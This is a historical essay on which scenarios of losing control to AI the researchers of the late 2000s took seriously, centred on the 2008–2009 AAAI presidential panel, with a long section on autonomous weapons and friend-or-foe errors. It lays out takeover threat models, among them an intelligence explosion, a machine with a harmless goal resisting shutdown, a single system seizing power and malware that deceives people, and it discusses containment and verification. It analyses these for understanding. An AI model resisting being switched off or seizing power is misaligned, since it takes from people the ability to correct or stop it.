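# Scenarios of losing control to intelligent machines: which ones AI researchers of the late 2000s took seriously, and why

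## Intelligent machines and the fear of losing control, around 2008

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to perceive, learn, reason and make decisions. Between about 2005 and 2010, AI researchers argued for the first time as a profession about whether people could lose control of such machines. The worry was much older. Novelists and film-makers had used it for decades, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good published a technical idea that added to it. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, commissioned a panel of well-known researchers to examine the question. Around the same time, a small conference on general intelligence, an institute in San Francisco and a research group at Oxford gave a platform to people who thought that humans might one day be unable to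 correct intelligent machines. Their reasons had little to do with robots resenting humans.

### What machines could and could not do

Almost every AI system of the period did one job, such as playing chess, answering customers' phone calls or steering a car, and could not apply that skill to anything else. Researchers called such systems "narrow AI".

Driverless cars were its most famous success. In 2004 the best robot in a desert race run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, covered 7.3 miles. A year later Stanley, a car from a Stanford team led by Thrun, drove all 132 miles of the course inside the ten-hour limit and won $2 million (Thrun, 2006, *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*). Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who co-chaired the AAAI panel, later wrote on a slide that the car had driven "blind", and credited Thrun with the point (Selman, *Intelligence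 Explosion*). That is a little unfair, because Stanley used a camera to find drivable ground. *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain* (Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues, including Thrun, 2006) describes the method. Lasers found a patch of drivable ground just in front of the car. Software recorded what that patch looked like in the camera image, searched the rest of the image for similar ground, and entered the result on a map from which the car planned its path. The team's analysis of the race logs showed that Stanley could not have driven fast enough to win without the camera, but the procedure had no way to identify objects, or even to tell a rock from a dog.

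Boss, the car that won DARPA's Urban Challenge in 2007, used satellite positioning, lasers, radars and cameras to drive in traffic. *Autonomous driving in urban environments* describes its three layers of planning: one chose the street, another determined when to change lanes and whose turn it was at a junction, and the lowest steered around obstacles. Boss drove very well by the standards of the day, but it could only drive.

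Indoors, progress was slower. In June 2009 PR2, a robot from the Silicon Valley company Willow Garage, found its way round an office building, located a power socket and plugged itself in. Popular Science (2009) told readers who feared robot overlords that the need for power had always been the one limit on full robot autonomy, and that this limit was now being removed. The headlines left out the conditions reported in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2014), which were that the doors could not have self-closing springs and nothing could stand in front of the socket. Household work was harder still. A robot that a team at Berkeley programmed in 2010 took almost half an hour to fold one towel, and KALW (2012), a San Francisco radio station, reported that a year's work had cut this to under six minutes. KALW also described a visit to Willow Garage during which the handlers gave up on a PR2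 after it had spent 40 minutes trying to fetch a bottle of juice from a refrigerator.

The New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) cited the socket-finding robot and, more alarmingly, the Predator drone as examples of current technology, though it acknowledged that a person controlled the drone remotely. It also cited computer worms that nobody could exterminate and a medical program, built by AAAI president Eric Horvitz, that questioned patients aloud and expressed sympathy at their answers. One physician, who said he had no time for sympathy himself, told Horvitz that the program was a great idea.

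In his slides, Selman offered an explanation for why so much remained out of reach. For fifty years researchers had written programs for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would give the machine a description of its surroundings, but nothing did, because robots could not really see or hear. Machines also lacked common sense. A person who reads that a large ball crashed through a table because it was made of Styrofoam knows at once that "it" refers to the table. Selman still listed such sentences among the open problems some five years after the panel met.

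These experiences influenced the whole debate. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Talk of machine takeover understandably seemed remote to someone who had spent a year on a towel. But slow progress bears on when capable machines might arrive, not on whether people could control them once they did. Even on timing, it was weaker evidence than it seemed. The core ideas of neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units, dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had moved away from them. Selman notes that the field did not predict their later success.

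### The terms of the debate

Human-level AI is a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, rather than just one. Machines had beaten people at single tasks for years. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, defeated the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. AAAI used the term more loosely in its instructions to the panel, referring to "human-level" abilities "along a variety of dimensions", so that a machine might match people in some respects and fall far short in others. The stronger notion is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* defines AGI in nearly the same words used here for human-level AI.

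Superintelligence is a system far more capable than any person in nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion, Good's phrase, is a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines designing better machines, and is one way superintelligence could arise. "The Singularity" is a vaguer and more popular term. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used it for a moment when smarter-than-human machines make change too fast to foresee, and by 2008 it also covered hopes of uploading minds into computers and living for ever. It is better to keep the Singularity and the intelligence explosion apart, because a person can think it possible that machines will improve machines without expecting to live for ever, but some writers treated them as the same thing.

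"Loss of control" caused the most confusion. AAAI asked its panel to consider the "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" but did not define the phrase. A useful definition is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace machines whose actions matter to them on a large scale. An ordinary accident such as a drone crash does not meet this definition, because the owners can still ground the fleet. A worm that nobody can remove from the world's computers comes closer, because people cannot stop it, but it does not qualify if the damage it does is modest.

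A takeover is a loss of control in which a machine, or a group of machines, gains decisive power over people against their will. People could also lose control without a takeover, for example by handing so many decisions to software that they could no longer manage without it.

### Who was arguing

Academic AI researchers were the largest group and for a long time the quietest. The AAAI panel drew on senior researchers, and the 25 names AAAI lists include Thrun, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. They built systems and knew how those systems failed. Selman recalled that they thought the warnings came from outside AI and were too alarmist.

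A much smaller community wanted to return to the field's original aim, a machine with general intelligence. It held its first full conference, AGI-08, in Memphis on 1–3 March 2008. In the call for papers, Williams's *CFP* (2007), the organisers asked above all for projects with a coherent theory of intelligence as a whole, an engineering plan and some concrete results. Their programme committee included people from IBM Research, Intel, Los Alamos National Laboratory and many universities. Even so, the community felt marginal. The Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* quotes Ben Goertzel, one of the community's leaders, as saying after the fourth conference that participants noticed less of a "wild-eyed maverick feel" than before.

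The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, existed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and its best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) admit that nobody knows how to build human-level AI and that one cannot be confident of seeing it within a few decades. They argue that nobody could rule it out either, and that the stakes were high enough to justify starting work on safety early. The institute also ran the annual Singularity Summit, which attracted speakers from well beyond its own circle. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* lists Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and Intel's chief technology officer among that year's speakers.

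Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, came to AI through the study of catastrophes in general. In 2002 Bostrom wrote about ways humanity might die out, including through AI, and in 2008 he and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included a long chapter on AI by Yudkowsky. That year the Oxford institute also published a report by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom on whether a human brain could be copied into software. The two institutes shared many ideas, and Yudkowsky and colleagues recommend Bostrom's work on three topics.

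The public mostly knew the subject from two authors who drew opposite conclusions. Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in 2000 and suggested that governments restrict such technologies worldwide. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, promised longer lives and greater wealth in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Waiting for the Rapture*, part of a special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, treated believers in the Singularity as a sect with a creed, and Horvitz also compared their ideas to the Rapture when he spoke to the New York Times. Kurzweil's popularity probably did the more sober arguments some harm, because researchers who encountered the intelligence explosion alongside such beliefs had an easy reason to ignore it.

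Some of the warnings that academics credited to outsiders came from people who were building AI systems, so any account of the profession's views depends on who counts as an AI researcher. Horvitz and Selman contrasted a "panel of experts" with futurists and science-fiction authors, a division that made the experts sceptics and the worriers amateurs. The AGI-08 conference shows that these groups overlapped. It took place "in cooperation with AAAI", and Peter Stone, a member of the AAAI panel, co-wrote an AGI-08 paper on how machines can transfer what they learn from one task to another. Goertzel, who co-chaired the programme committee, was also the Singularity Institute's director of research. Hugo de Garis reported there on a project in China to build an artificial brain, then gave a talk called "The Artilect War" (an artilect is his term for an artificial intellect) at the conference's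 workshop on social and ethical implications. At the same workshop, Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives", an argument about machine motives on which the Singularity Institute relied heavily.

Selection biases the evidence in both directions. The AAAI president chose panellists for their achievements in AI as it then was, which meant narrow AI. A 2009 survey by Baum and two colleagues (*Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*) asked people at the second AGI conference how long human-level AI would take, and few people attend such a conference if they think the goal is hopeless. Neither group represents AI researchers as a whole, so a statement that the profession dismissed or feared a scenario means little unless the reader knows which of these people it describes.

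### Five questions and seven scenarios

The scenarios differed so much that a general judgment about "the danger of AI" was nearly useless. They can be compared by asking what acts, why it acts, how it gains power, how fast this happens, and what would stop it.

In these scenarios, the harm may come from a single program, an army of robots, a criminal with good software, or no one in particular. Films and the serious literature differed on why it would happen. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed the resentful robot as fiction and worried instead that a powerful, indifferent machine might have other uses for the energy and materials that people need to live. A machine might also do harm through error, or because its owner told it to. These causes call for different remedies, since better testing may fix an error but will not stop an owner with bad intentions.

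The question storytellers skip most often is how the machine gains power. Intelligence alone doesn't give a machine power, so a believable account has to include a source of it, such as weapons, money, network access, persuasion or authority that people hand over freely. Speed matters because people have time to notice and respond to slow trouble, whereas a change that takes days may be over before any government meets. Around 2008, the most common answer to what would stop such a machine was that machines weren't capable of such things. This was true, but their lack of ability was the one safeguard that AI researchers were working to remove. A scenario therefore deserves concern to the extent that the machine could also get past off switches, rival machines, laws and physical limits.

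Seven scenarios account for most of what people feared:

1. Armed robots revolt, kill the wrong people by mistake, or enable a small group to seize power.
2. The Internet grows so complex that it becomes self-aware, although nobody designed it to, and begins to act for itself.
3. Machines design better machines, which design better ones again, until people can no longer follow or direct the process.
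4. A machine with a harmless goal resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off.
5. A single system pulls so far ahead of people and of every rival machine that it takes power over the world.
6. Malicious software learns to impersonate people, and spreads and deceives faster than anyone can contain it.
7. People hand work and decisions to machines a little at a time, each step sensible in itself, until they can no longer take them back.

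## The AAAI panel of 2008–2009 and its verdicts

Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who commissioned the panel, later told the New York Times that technology enthusiasts and people worried about intelligent machines had become so vocal that the society would eventually have had to offer some assessment. The panel therefore began largely as a reply to people outside the profession. Horvitz, Selman and their colleagues worked from a charge that referred to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, Vinge's writings on the Singularity, and the Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. Their task was to separate myths about the long-term future from realistic concerns, and to consider whether research guidelines or policies constraining the behaviour of autonomous systems would help.

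### How the panel worked

The 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair Selman, split into three groups. David McAllester, head of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led the group on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe led a group on disruptive advances and when they might arrive, and David Waltz led one on ethics and law.

After several months of email and telephone calls, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* dates the meeting to 21–22 February and names 19 of the 25 members in a group photograph. The New York Times gave the date as 25 February, probably by mistake.

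The chairs chose Asilomar mainly because they thought it was a fabulous place to reflect, but also for its history. In 1975 molecular biologists had met there to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and their meeting led to safety guidelines. Horvitz and Selman hoped to produce a report as crisp as the biologists' and as easy for the public to follow. But they thought AI's situation was otherwise different, because the field had progressed steadily, while the biologists had met during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, after a sudden advance that needed an urgent response.

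On 15 July 2009 the chairs moderated a one-hour session on the study at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists six speakers, including Tambe, Waltz and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. McAllester, whose group had dealt with control, was not one of them.

An interim report by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, followed in August. Newspapers had led readers to expect a full report later that year, but it seems never to have appeared. When the chairs reprinted the interim report in a 2012 book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, they described the final report as not yet issued. In June 2026 AAAI's web page on the panel offered only the interim report, the slides from Pasadena and a link to the New York Times story. The panel's verdicts therefore have to be pieced together from a short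 summary by two of its members, from journalism, and from slides and memos that members wrote years later.

### What it concluded

The members were optimistic about AI overall and expected it to do a great deal of good in healthcare, transport, education and scientific research. The table compares their conclusions with the seven scenarios, which were arranged later and not by the panel.

| Scenario | What the panel concluded | Source |
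|---|---|---|
| Armed robots | Robots that can kill autonomously existed already or soon would. Members doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. There is no recorded view on a small group using robots to seize power. | The New York Times; Horvitz and Selman |
| A self-aware Internet | Members generally discounted it. | The New York Times |
| Machines that design better machines | Members were sceptical overall, but some wanted research to define an intelligence explosion and learn how likely it was. | Horvitz and Selman |
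| A harmless goal and resistance to being switched off | There is no separate verdict. Members wanted better methods for verifying what complex systems will do. | Horvitz and Selman |
| A single system that takes over | Members generally discounted highly centralised superintelligence. | The New York Times |
| Malware that impersonates people | Criminal use of AI was easy to imagine, and research on defences should start before it happened. | The New York Times; Horvitz and Selman |
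| Handing over work and decisions | Job losses were a legitimate concern. Members wanted machines that could explain themselves and pass control smoothly to people. There is no verdict on whether dependence could become irreversible. | The New York Times; Horvitz and Selman |

Only the newspaper reports several of these verdicts. The interim report does not mention a self-aware Internet or unemployment, and it mentions weapons only as an example, alongside medical treatment, of high-stakes decisions that machines might one day make or advise on. The newspaper had interviewed participants, so there is little reason to doubt its account. But neither source gives a vote count, so "generally" and "overall" could mean anything from a modest majority to near-unanimity.

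The most surprising gap is in the row on switching off. Omohundro had presented his argument about machine motives almost a year before the members met at Asilomar, but the interim report does not answer it. McAllester's group had set out to examine the concerns of lay people and the stories popularized by science fiction, and a reply to those stories does not address Omohundro's argument.

The panel worried about opaque systems but treated them as a practical problem. The interim report recommends research on making machine learning and reasoning more transparent, so that a machine could explain its reasoning, its goals and how uncertain it was. It lists this under shorter-term challenges, as a way to help people and machines work together. Transparency matters just as much to the long-term question of control, because people will struggle to correct a system if they cannot tell what it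 is trying to do.

Waltz's group discussed who should pay when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw, and the effects of machines that appear to care about people but feel nothing. Neither topic directly concerns loss of control. Two of the panel's three groups, including Waltz's, worked on problems that would arise even if no machine came close to human-level AI.

### The reasons it gave

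The interim report states the panel's doubts more fully than its reasons for them, of which it gives roughly two. One is that the public, novelists and futurists tend to dwell on utopia and catastrophe and overlook the ordinary benefits and difficulties of AI. That may well be true of the people who fear catastrophe, but it has no bearing on whether their fear is correct. The other is the slow pace of the field, which the chairs used to explain why AI did not need the urgent response that the biologists had needed in 1975.

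Selman later recalled a general feeling that developments required careful study but no urgent action. This suggests that much of the scepticism was about timing, and that some members who called an intelligence explosion unlikely may have meant that it was unlikely soon. But estimates of timing were very loose. McAllester wrote on his blog that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used to say that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years, a remark Scott Alexander quotes in his blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. McCarthy was not on the panel, but if the uncertainty was anywhere near that wide, slow progress up to 2009 offered only modest reassurance.

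The panel was much more willing to act on malicious software. Horvitz and Selman describe programs that might study a person or an organisation for a long time, through many channels of information, and then do something damaging, perhaps in secret. As far as they knew, nobody had yet built one. They still recommended starting research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before any evidence of such crimes appeared.

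The panel applied a different standard to an intelligence explosion. Neither danger had materialised, but the panel took this as a reason to start early on malware, while for an intelligence explosion it recommended telling people that the danger was remote. The interim report does not defend this difference, though there is a reasonable argument for it. Worms were already spreading through the world's computers, and adding some learning to a worm is a fairly small step, while nobody had a convincing account of how the AI of 2009 would lead to a machine that could design its own successor.

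### How the press told it

The New York Times broke the story on 25 July 2009, before the interim report came out. It described a group of scientists "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence" who were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. The caption under a photograph of the Willow Garage robot read "Servant now, master later?" Later in the article, the Times reported that the same scientists thought HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a long way off and generally discounted superintelligence. New Scientist followed two days later with "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?"

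The alarm grew as others passed the story on. The Week's *When robots outsmart us*, a round-up of commentary, quoted a blogger who listed frightening recent news and concluded that it was no wonder AAAI was worried. The list included a claim that a self-aware Internet might already exist, an idea the panel had discounted. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panel's members, wrote in *The Singularity* (2009) that the New York Times article read a bit like bad science fiction.

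Fortnow had a point about the tone, since the article exaggerated how alarmed the scientists were, but the panel did debate limits on research. The panel's charge included research guidelines, and the article's account of Horvitz's views says that some research might be done in a high-security laboratory. Slides by Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, also list research guidelines and "relevance of containment" among the panel's longer-term findings. Containment here means keeping a system where it cannot affect the outside world. The interim report, which was the chairs' own summary, mentions neither subject.

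Paul Berg, the Nobel laureate who had organised the 1975 meeting, told the newspaper that scientists should speak to the public early because they had waited too long over genetically modified food. By then, he thought, the two sides were so entrenched that they talked past each other. In his memo *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) raised a similar concern, asking whether anxiety about loss of control might slow or shut down AI research that would otherwise benefit people. AI researchers had an obvious interest in preventing that, which is a good reason to want to see the evidence behind their verdict, even though it does not make the verdict wrong.

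### Disagreement among the members

McAllester disagreed sharply with the panel's overall verdict. Days after the New York Times story, Fortnow published an account of a conversation in which McAllester predicted two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", meaning that people could converse easily with computers. They would notice it when automated help systems became helpful, and later computers would be fun to talk to. The second was the "AI chain reaction", in which a computer turns itself into a better version of itself, which then does the same. McAllester thought computers would need this second step before they could do everything people can do. He would not commit to a date, but according to *The Singularity* he said it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

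The chain reaction McAllester described is an intelligence explosion, so the head of the group that examined the idea believed in it, although the panel as a whole was sceptical. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a newspaper article, without giving its date, in which McAllester calls the Singularity an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Fortnow believed that people have a self-awareness and a way of reasoning that no computer can match, so he disagreed with McAllester and expected that the Singularity would never come. Several of Fortnow's readers objected that he had not said what this extra ability was. The interim report does not use his argument, and its authors may not have shared it.

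Mitchell told the New York Times that he had arrived at Asilomar very optimistic about AI and convinced that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. The meeting made him want to be more outspoken, and the example he gave was the vast amount of data that companies and others collect about people's lives. He did not say that he had come to expect an intelligence explosion, or that he now agreed with Joy. His case shows that the discussions could influence a senior researcher, though the concern he named was about a problem that already existed.

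The later summaries describe more disagreement than the interim report did. Grosz (2015) writes in the slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the panel found differences of opinion within the AI community about disruption, loss of control, and utopian or dystopian futures. Horvitz also lists differences over the rise of superintelligence. Both wrote after opinion in the field had begun to shift, and hindsight may have influenced what they included. But McAllester's statements date from July 2009, so at least some of the disagreement existed at the time.

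### What critics said, and how far they were right

The interim report's advice on communication is its weakest part. McAllester's group suggested telling people outside AI that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. But the report does not give those reasons, and no final report did either, so readers had little to rely on except the members' standing.

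The advice also fits poorly with another suggestion in the same passage. Some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, distinguish different kinds, and find out how likely and how risky each kind was. That was sensible, but people who still need to define something and estimate its likelihood are in a poor position to assure the public that it is improbable. In the panel's defence, one can doubt every version of an idea proposed so far and still admit that a clearer version might deserve another look. The interim report was also only a summary, but this defence is much weaker because no full report followed.

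Other critics objected to the choice of members. Wallach and Allen pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (July 2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had taken part. Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that make morally acceptable decisions, and Wallach and Allen had just published a book on it. The list of members also includes none of the best-known people who had argued for taking an intelligence explosion seriously, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Omohundro or Goertzel. The panel reviewed earlier writings on the subject, but an opponent in the room could have corrected misunderstandings and might have forced members to answer Omohundro. The chairs accepted part of this criticism in advance, since the interim report recommends bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

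Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, made a more fundamental criticism in a comment printed with the 2012 version of Horvitz and Selman. He thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at waiting so long for a breakthrough. Without one, he argued, people inevitably think about AI in terms of the narrow systems they already have. He thought a breakthrough might still come fairly soon, and he proposed assuming that human-level AI was possible and asking how long people would have before they could no longer control its development, and how such machines would behave if their interests conflicted with ours.

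The interim report largely supports his criticism, because it relies on the pace of the field so far and hardly considers what a sudden advance would change. Arel also named deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, as a promising approach, and it later transformed the field. But in later slides, Grosz lists among the panel's findings technical surprises that might cause a jump in capabilities, with deep learning as the example, and Horvitz has a similar entry on machine learning. If members did discuss this in 2009, they were less confined to current systems than Arel supposed, and the chairs left out one of the panel's most far-sighted points. The example may equally have been added later, because deep learning was widely discussed by 2015.

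Vinge, whose writings the panel had reviewed, also wrote a surprisingly friendly comment on the 2012 reprint. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and computers was important, and called it the most important measure for a good outcome. He did not address the panel's doubts about the Singularity, but wrote as if it were coming and would attract more and more people, mostly for happy reasons.

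The panel's requests for research were better than its reassurances. It asked for ways to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Strictly, verifying a program means proving mathematically that it will stay within stated limits whatever input it receives. According to Horvitz, members reviewed existing work on rules that could be seen as modern, more formal versions of Asimov's Laws. He named theorem proving, decision theory and program verification as tools for extending this work.

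Such proofs are difficult to extend to a machine that acts in the world, because somebody must first state exactly what counts as safe, and the proof holds only for surroundings that match its assumptions. A household robot meets something unexpected every day, unlike a program that sorts a list. Grosz therefore says that the behaviour of autonomous systems, especially those that interact with people, is much harder to guarantee than that of closed ones. Someone who feared a takeover would have asked for much the same research, so in practice the panel was closer to the people it doubted than its verdicts suggest. Horvitz's memo acknowledges that progress on this research would bear on fears of losing control.

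The panel's most lasting result was a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University, with a new assessment every five years. Horvitz concluded that a single study could not deal with so many questions, and Stanford accepted his proposal in 2014. Peter Stone chaired the first assessment panel, and five of its 17 members, including Stone, had served on the AAAI panel. Horvitz records that this time they worked with scholars of law, economics and public policy. Loss of control of AI systems was one of eighteen topics proposed in the memo that set out the study's agenda.

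## Armed robots: revolt, error and seizure of power

Most people who imagine machines taking over picture an army of robots. Such an army might revolt, kill the wrong people while following orders, or work as intended for someone seeking power. The AAAI panel's view that killer robots already existed or soon would makes all three scenarios more pressing, but it doesn't mean that any of them is likely.

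An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. The remotely flown Predator did not meet this definition. Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy mounts on ships as a last defence against incoming missiles, comes much closer. According to Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Phalanx seems to attack without human approval. They also describe a sentry robot, developed by Samsung for South Korea, that could question intruders and fire by itself. Some autonomous weapons use no AI at all, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

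### Robots that revolt

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was one of the few academics who publicly defended the idea of a machine takeover. His book *March of the Machines* (1997) imagines a world ruled by machines in 2050. Warwick argues that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger or faster. Machines can become more intelligent than people, since computers, unlike brains, don't have to fit inside a skull, and he concludes that they will therefore dominate people in the same way. He took this seriously enough to have surgeons connect electronics to a nerve in his arm, and he argued that people could keep up by merging with machines.

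Most roboticists dismissed the conclusion, mainly because it does not account for motive. People dominate animals partly because they want their meat, wool, land and labour. Those wants come from evolution, whereas a robot has only the goals its engineers give it. Deep Blue, for example, won at chess without wanting anything. This is a good answer to fears of an ambitious or resentful robot, but not to Omohundro's argument about machines that resist being switched off, which does not depend on either trait.

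Roboticists also knew that their machines had limited abilities and depended on people. An army needs fuel, ammunition, spare parts and repairs, and people supplied all of these, so rebelling robots would have stopped when their batteries ran out. In the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, the engineer Daniel Wolpert remarked that no robot could match the dexterity of a five-year-old child. Lin and colleagues thought it would be quite some time before robots could fully manufacture other robots.

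That reassurance holds only while robots remain helpless. The NESS's *I for one welcome our new robotic overlords* (2008), a blog post from a sceptics' society, called a takeover like the one in *The Terminator* unlikely this century. Yet it also proposed that nobody should ever build intelligent military robots that could repair themselves, secure their own power or make more robots. A revolt would need those abilities, so the proposal would deliberately keep robots dependent. A robotics researcher's web page, *No Evil Robots*, goes further and tells colleagues that if they decline to build autonomous killer robots, the robots cannot take over the world. That is true only if engineers everywhere decline. Lin and colleagues thought that a country which gave up such weapons alone would mostly put itself at a disadvantage.

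Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist who studies robots, told the University of Cambridge that people's fear of robots had more to do with their fear of each other than with the machines. This may well explain why stories of robot revolt are so popular. She added that no robot had yet risen up, but that is weak evidence against a future revolt, because no robot had been capable of one.

The Navy report treats "robots running amok" as a technical problem that could result from a robot's own learning, robots that build and revise other robots, a malfunction, a programming error, or hacking. It singles out hacking as a near-term possibility. A switch that shuts the robot down is one safeguard, but an enemy who learned to use it could disable a whole force. Armies therefore have a reason to make their robots harder to stop, regardless of the robots' own goals.

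### Robots that kill the wrong people

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thought the trouble with military robots was their stupidity, not ambition. On 27 February 2008 he gave a keynote address at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence institute in London. *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008), which announced the talk, said he would warn of an international robot arms race and of robots replacing suicide bombers as a standard terrorist weapon. CounterVortex's *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"*, which reprints a New Scientist article, quotes him as saying that he became "really scared" after studying the plans of the United States and other countries.

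Congress wanted a third of the aircraft for deep strikes to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Sharkey counted more than 4,000 semi-autonomous American robots already in Iraq. Most did useful, unthreatening work, such as finding roadside bombs, and soldiers remotely fired the weapons on those that were armed. Sharkey was worried about the next step, and TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots* reports his estimate that a robot able to tell friend from foe was at least 50 years away.

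Later that year Sharkey wrote that armies were going to leave decisions about killing to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". He expected autonomous weapons to arrive piecemeal, with little warning, and wanted international law in place before they did. In *Danger, danger* (Times Higher Education, 2009), he said that the military had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction", a complaint scientists usually made about people who feared robots rather than people who trusted them. He meant that advances in recognising speech and faces did not amount to real intelligence.

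In October 2007 a semi-autonomous anti-aircraft gun of the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. The following April, reports from Iraq claimed that armed American robots called SWORDS had pointed their machine guns at friendly soldiers without a command. Later reports denied this but said the robots had malfunctioned during development and testing. The South African accident shows that an automated gun can kill many people before anyone stops it. It is poor evidence about machine judgment, though, because a purely mechanical fault could have had the same result.

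The error scenario closest to a loss of control is one in which automated systems turn a small error into a large one too quickly for people to stop it. Lin and colleagues compare this risk in military systems with the power cuts of 2003, when a single fallen tree set off a chain of automatic shutdowns across the eastern United States and Canada. Tens of millions of customers lost power, and the operators had practically no time to intervene. If two hostile countries had weapons that reacted to each other that quickly, a false alarm could become a battle before a commander on either side understood what was happening.

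Critics also feared that robots would make governments readier to fight, since fewer of their own soldiers would die. Lin and colleagues replied that the same argument would apply to body armour and battlefield medicine. That is fair up to a point, but neither armour nor medicine lets a government attack without sending anyone.

Capture was a more practical worry. An enemy who traps a ground robot may get a working machine to copy or reprogram, rather than the wreckage left when an aircraft is shot down. Engineers could let robots defend themselves against capture, but a robot quick to defend itself is also more likely to shoot a civilian who comes too close.

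### Why 99% accuracy is not enough

Telling friend from foe is hard when most people are neither, because even a robot with a low error rate can flag more civilians than combatants. Suppose a sentry robot watches 100,000 people in a city, of whom 100 are combatants, and it classifies 99% of combatants and 99% of civilians correctly. It would flag 99 combatants and 999 civilians. If it shot everyone it flagged, it would kill about ten civilians for each combatant.

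Better sensors would help, but to kill no more civilians than combatants, the robot could misjudge only about one civilian in a thousand. The table compares two other ways of reducing the errors.

| Invented case | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot alone, in the city | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| The robot in the city, with a person who checks each flag, is also 99% accurate and makes unrelated mistakes | 98 | 10 | 91% |
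| The robot alone, in a battle zone where half of the 100,000 people are combatants | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |

A human check removes almost all the wrong targets if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the robot's. An operator who sees the same blurred image as the robot and has a few seconds to decide will probably make many of the same mistakes. A law that only requires a person to approve each attack could therefore remove far fewer wrong targets than the table shows.

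The battle zone resembles a proposal that Lin and colleagues trace to Sharkey, to confine combat robots to areas of heavy fighting, which civilians have presumably fled. They also discuss a proposal by John Canning of the Naval Surface Warfare Center that robots should attack weapons and not the people holding them. Sharkey answered that a robot might not be able to tell a weapon from an ice-cream cone in a child's hand. Restricting the area is the more promising of the two, but it protects civilians only if they really have left.

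Soldiers also misjudge people, but they do not shoot everyone they suspect, because they can call out, wait or take a closer look. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought a robot could do this better.

### Whether a robot could be a better soldier

Arkin argued that people behave so badly in war that robots could break the laws of war less often, though he did not claim that robots would be faultless. Lin and colleagues, who largely agree with him, cite a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating a civilian unnecessarily, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Fear, anger and revenge drive many war crimes, and a robot has none of them. It also has no need to protect its own life, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It could also record what the soldiers around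 it did.

He also proposed a way to build one. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, recommends Arkin's 117-page technical report to readers of his security blog and quotes its summary. The design places what Arkin called an ethical governor between the robot's decision to shoot and the weapon. The governor permits a shot only if no rule forbids it and the robot's orders require it. Arkin described these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

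Such a governor depends on data from the rest of the robot. If the vision system mistakenly detects a gun in a child's hands, the governor will apply the rules correctly to a false description. Sharkey's objection therefore holds even if Arkin's logic has no flaw. The rules are also too vague to program easily. The duty to minimise harm to civilians does not specify whether an attack on one senior commander may kill five civilians, so somebody would have to set a limit in the software.

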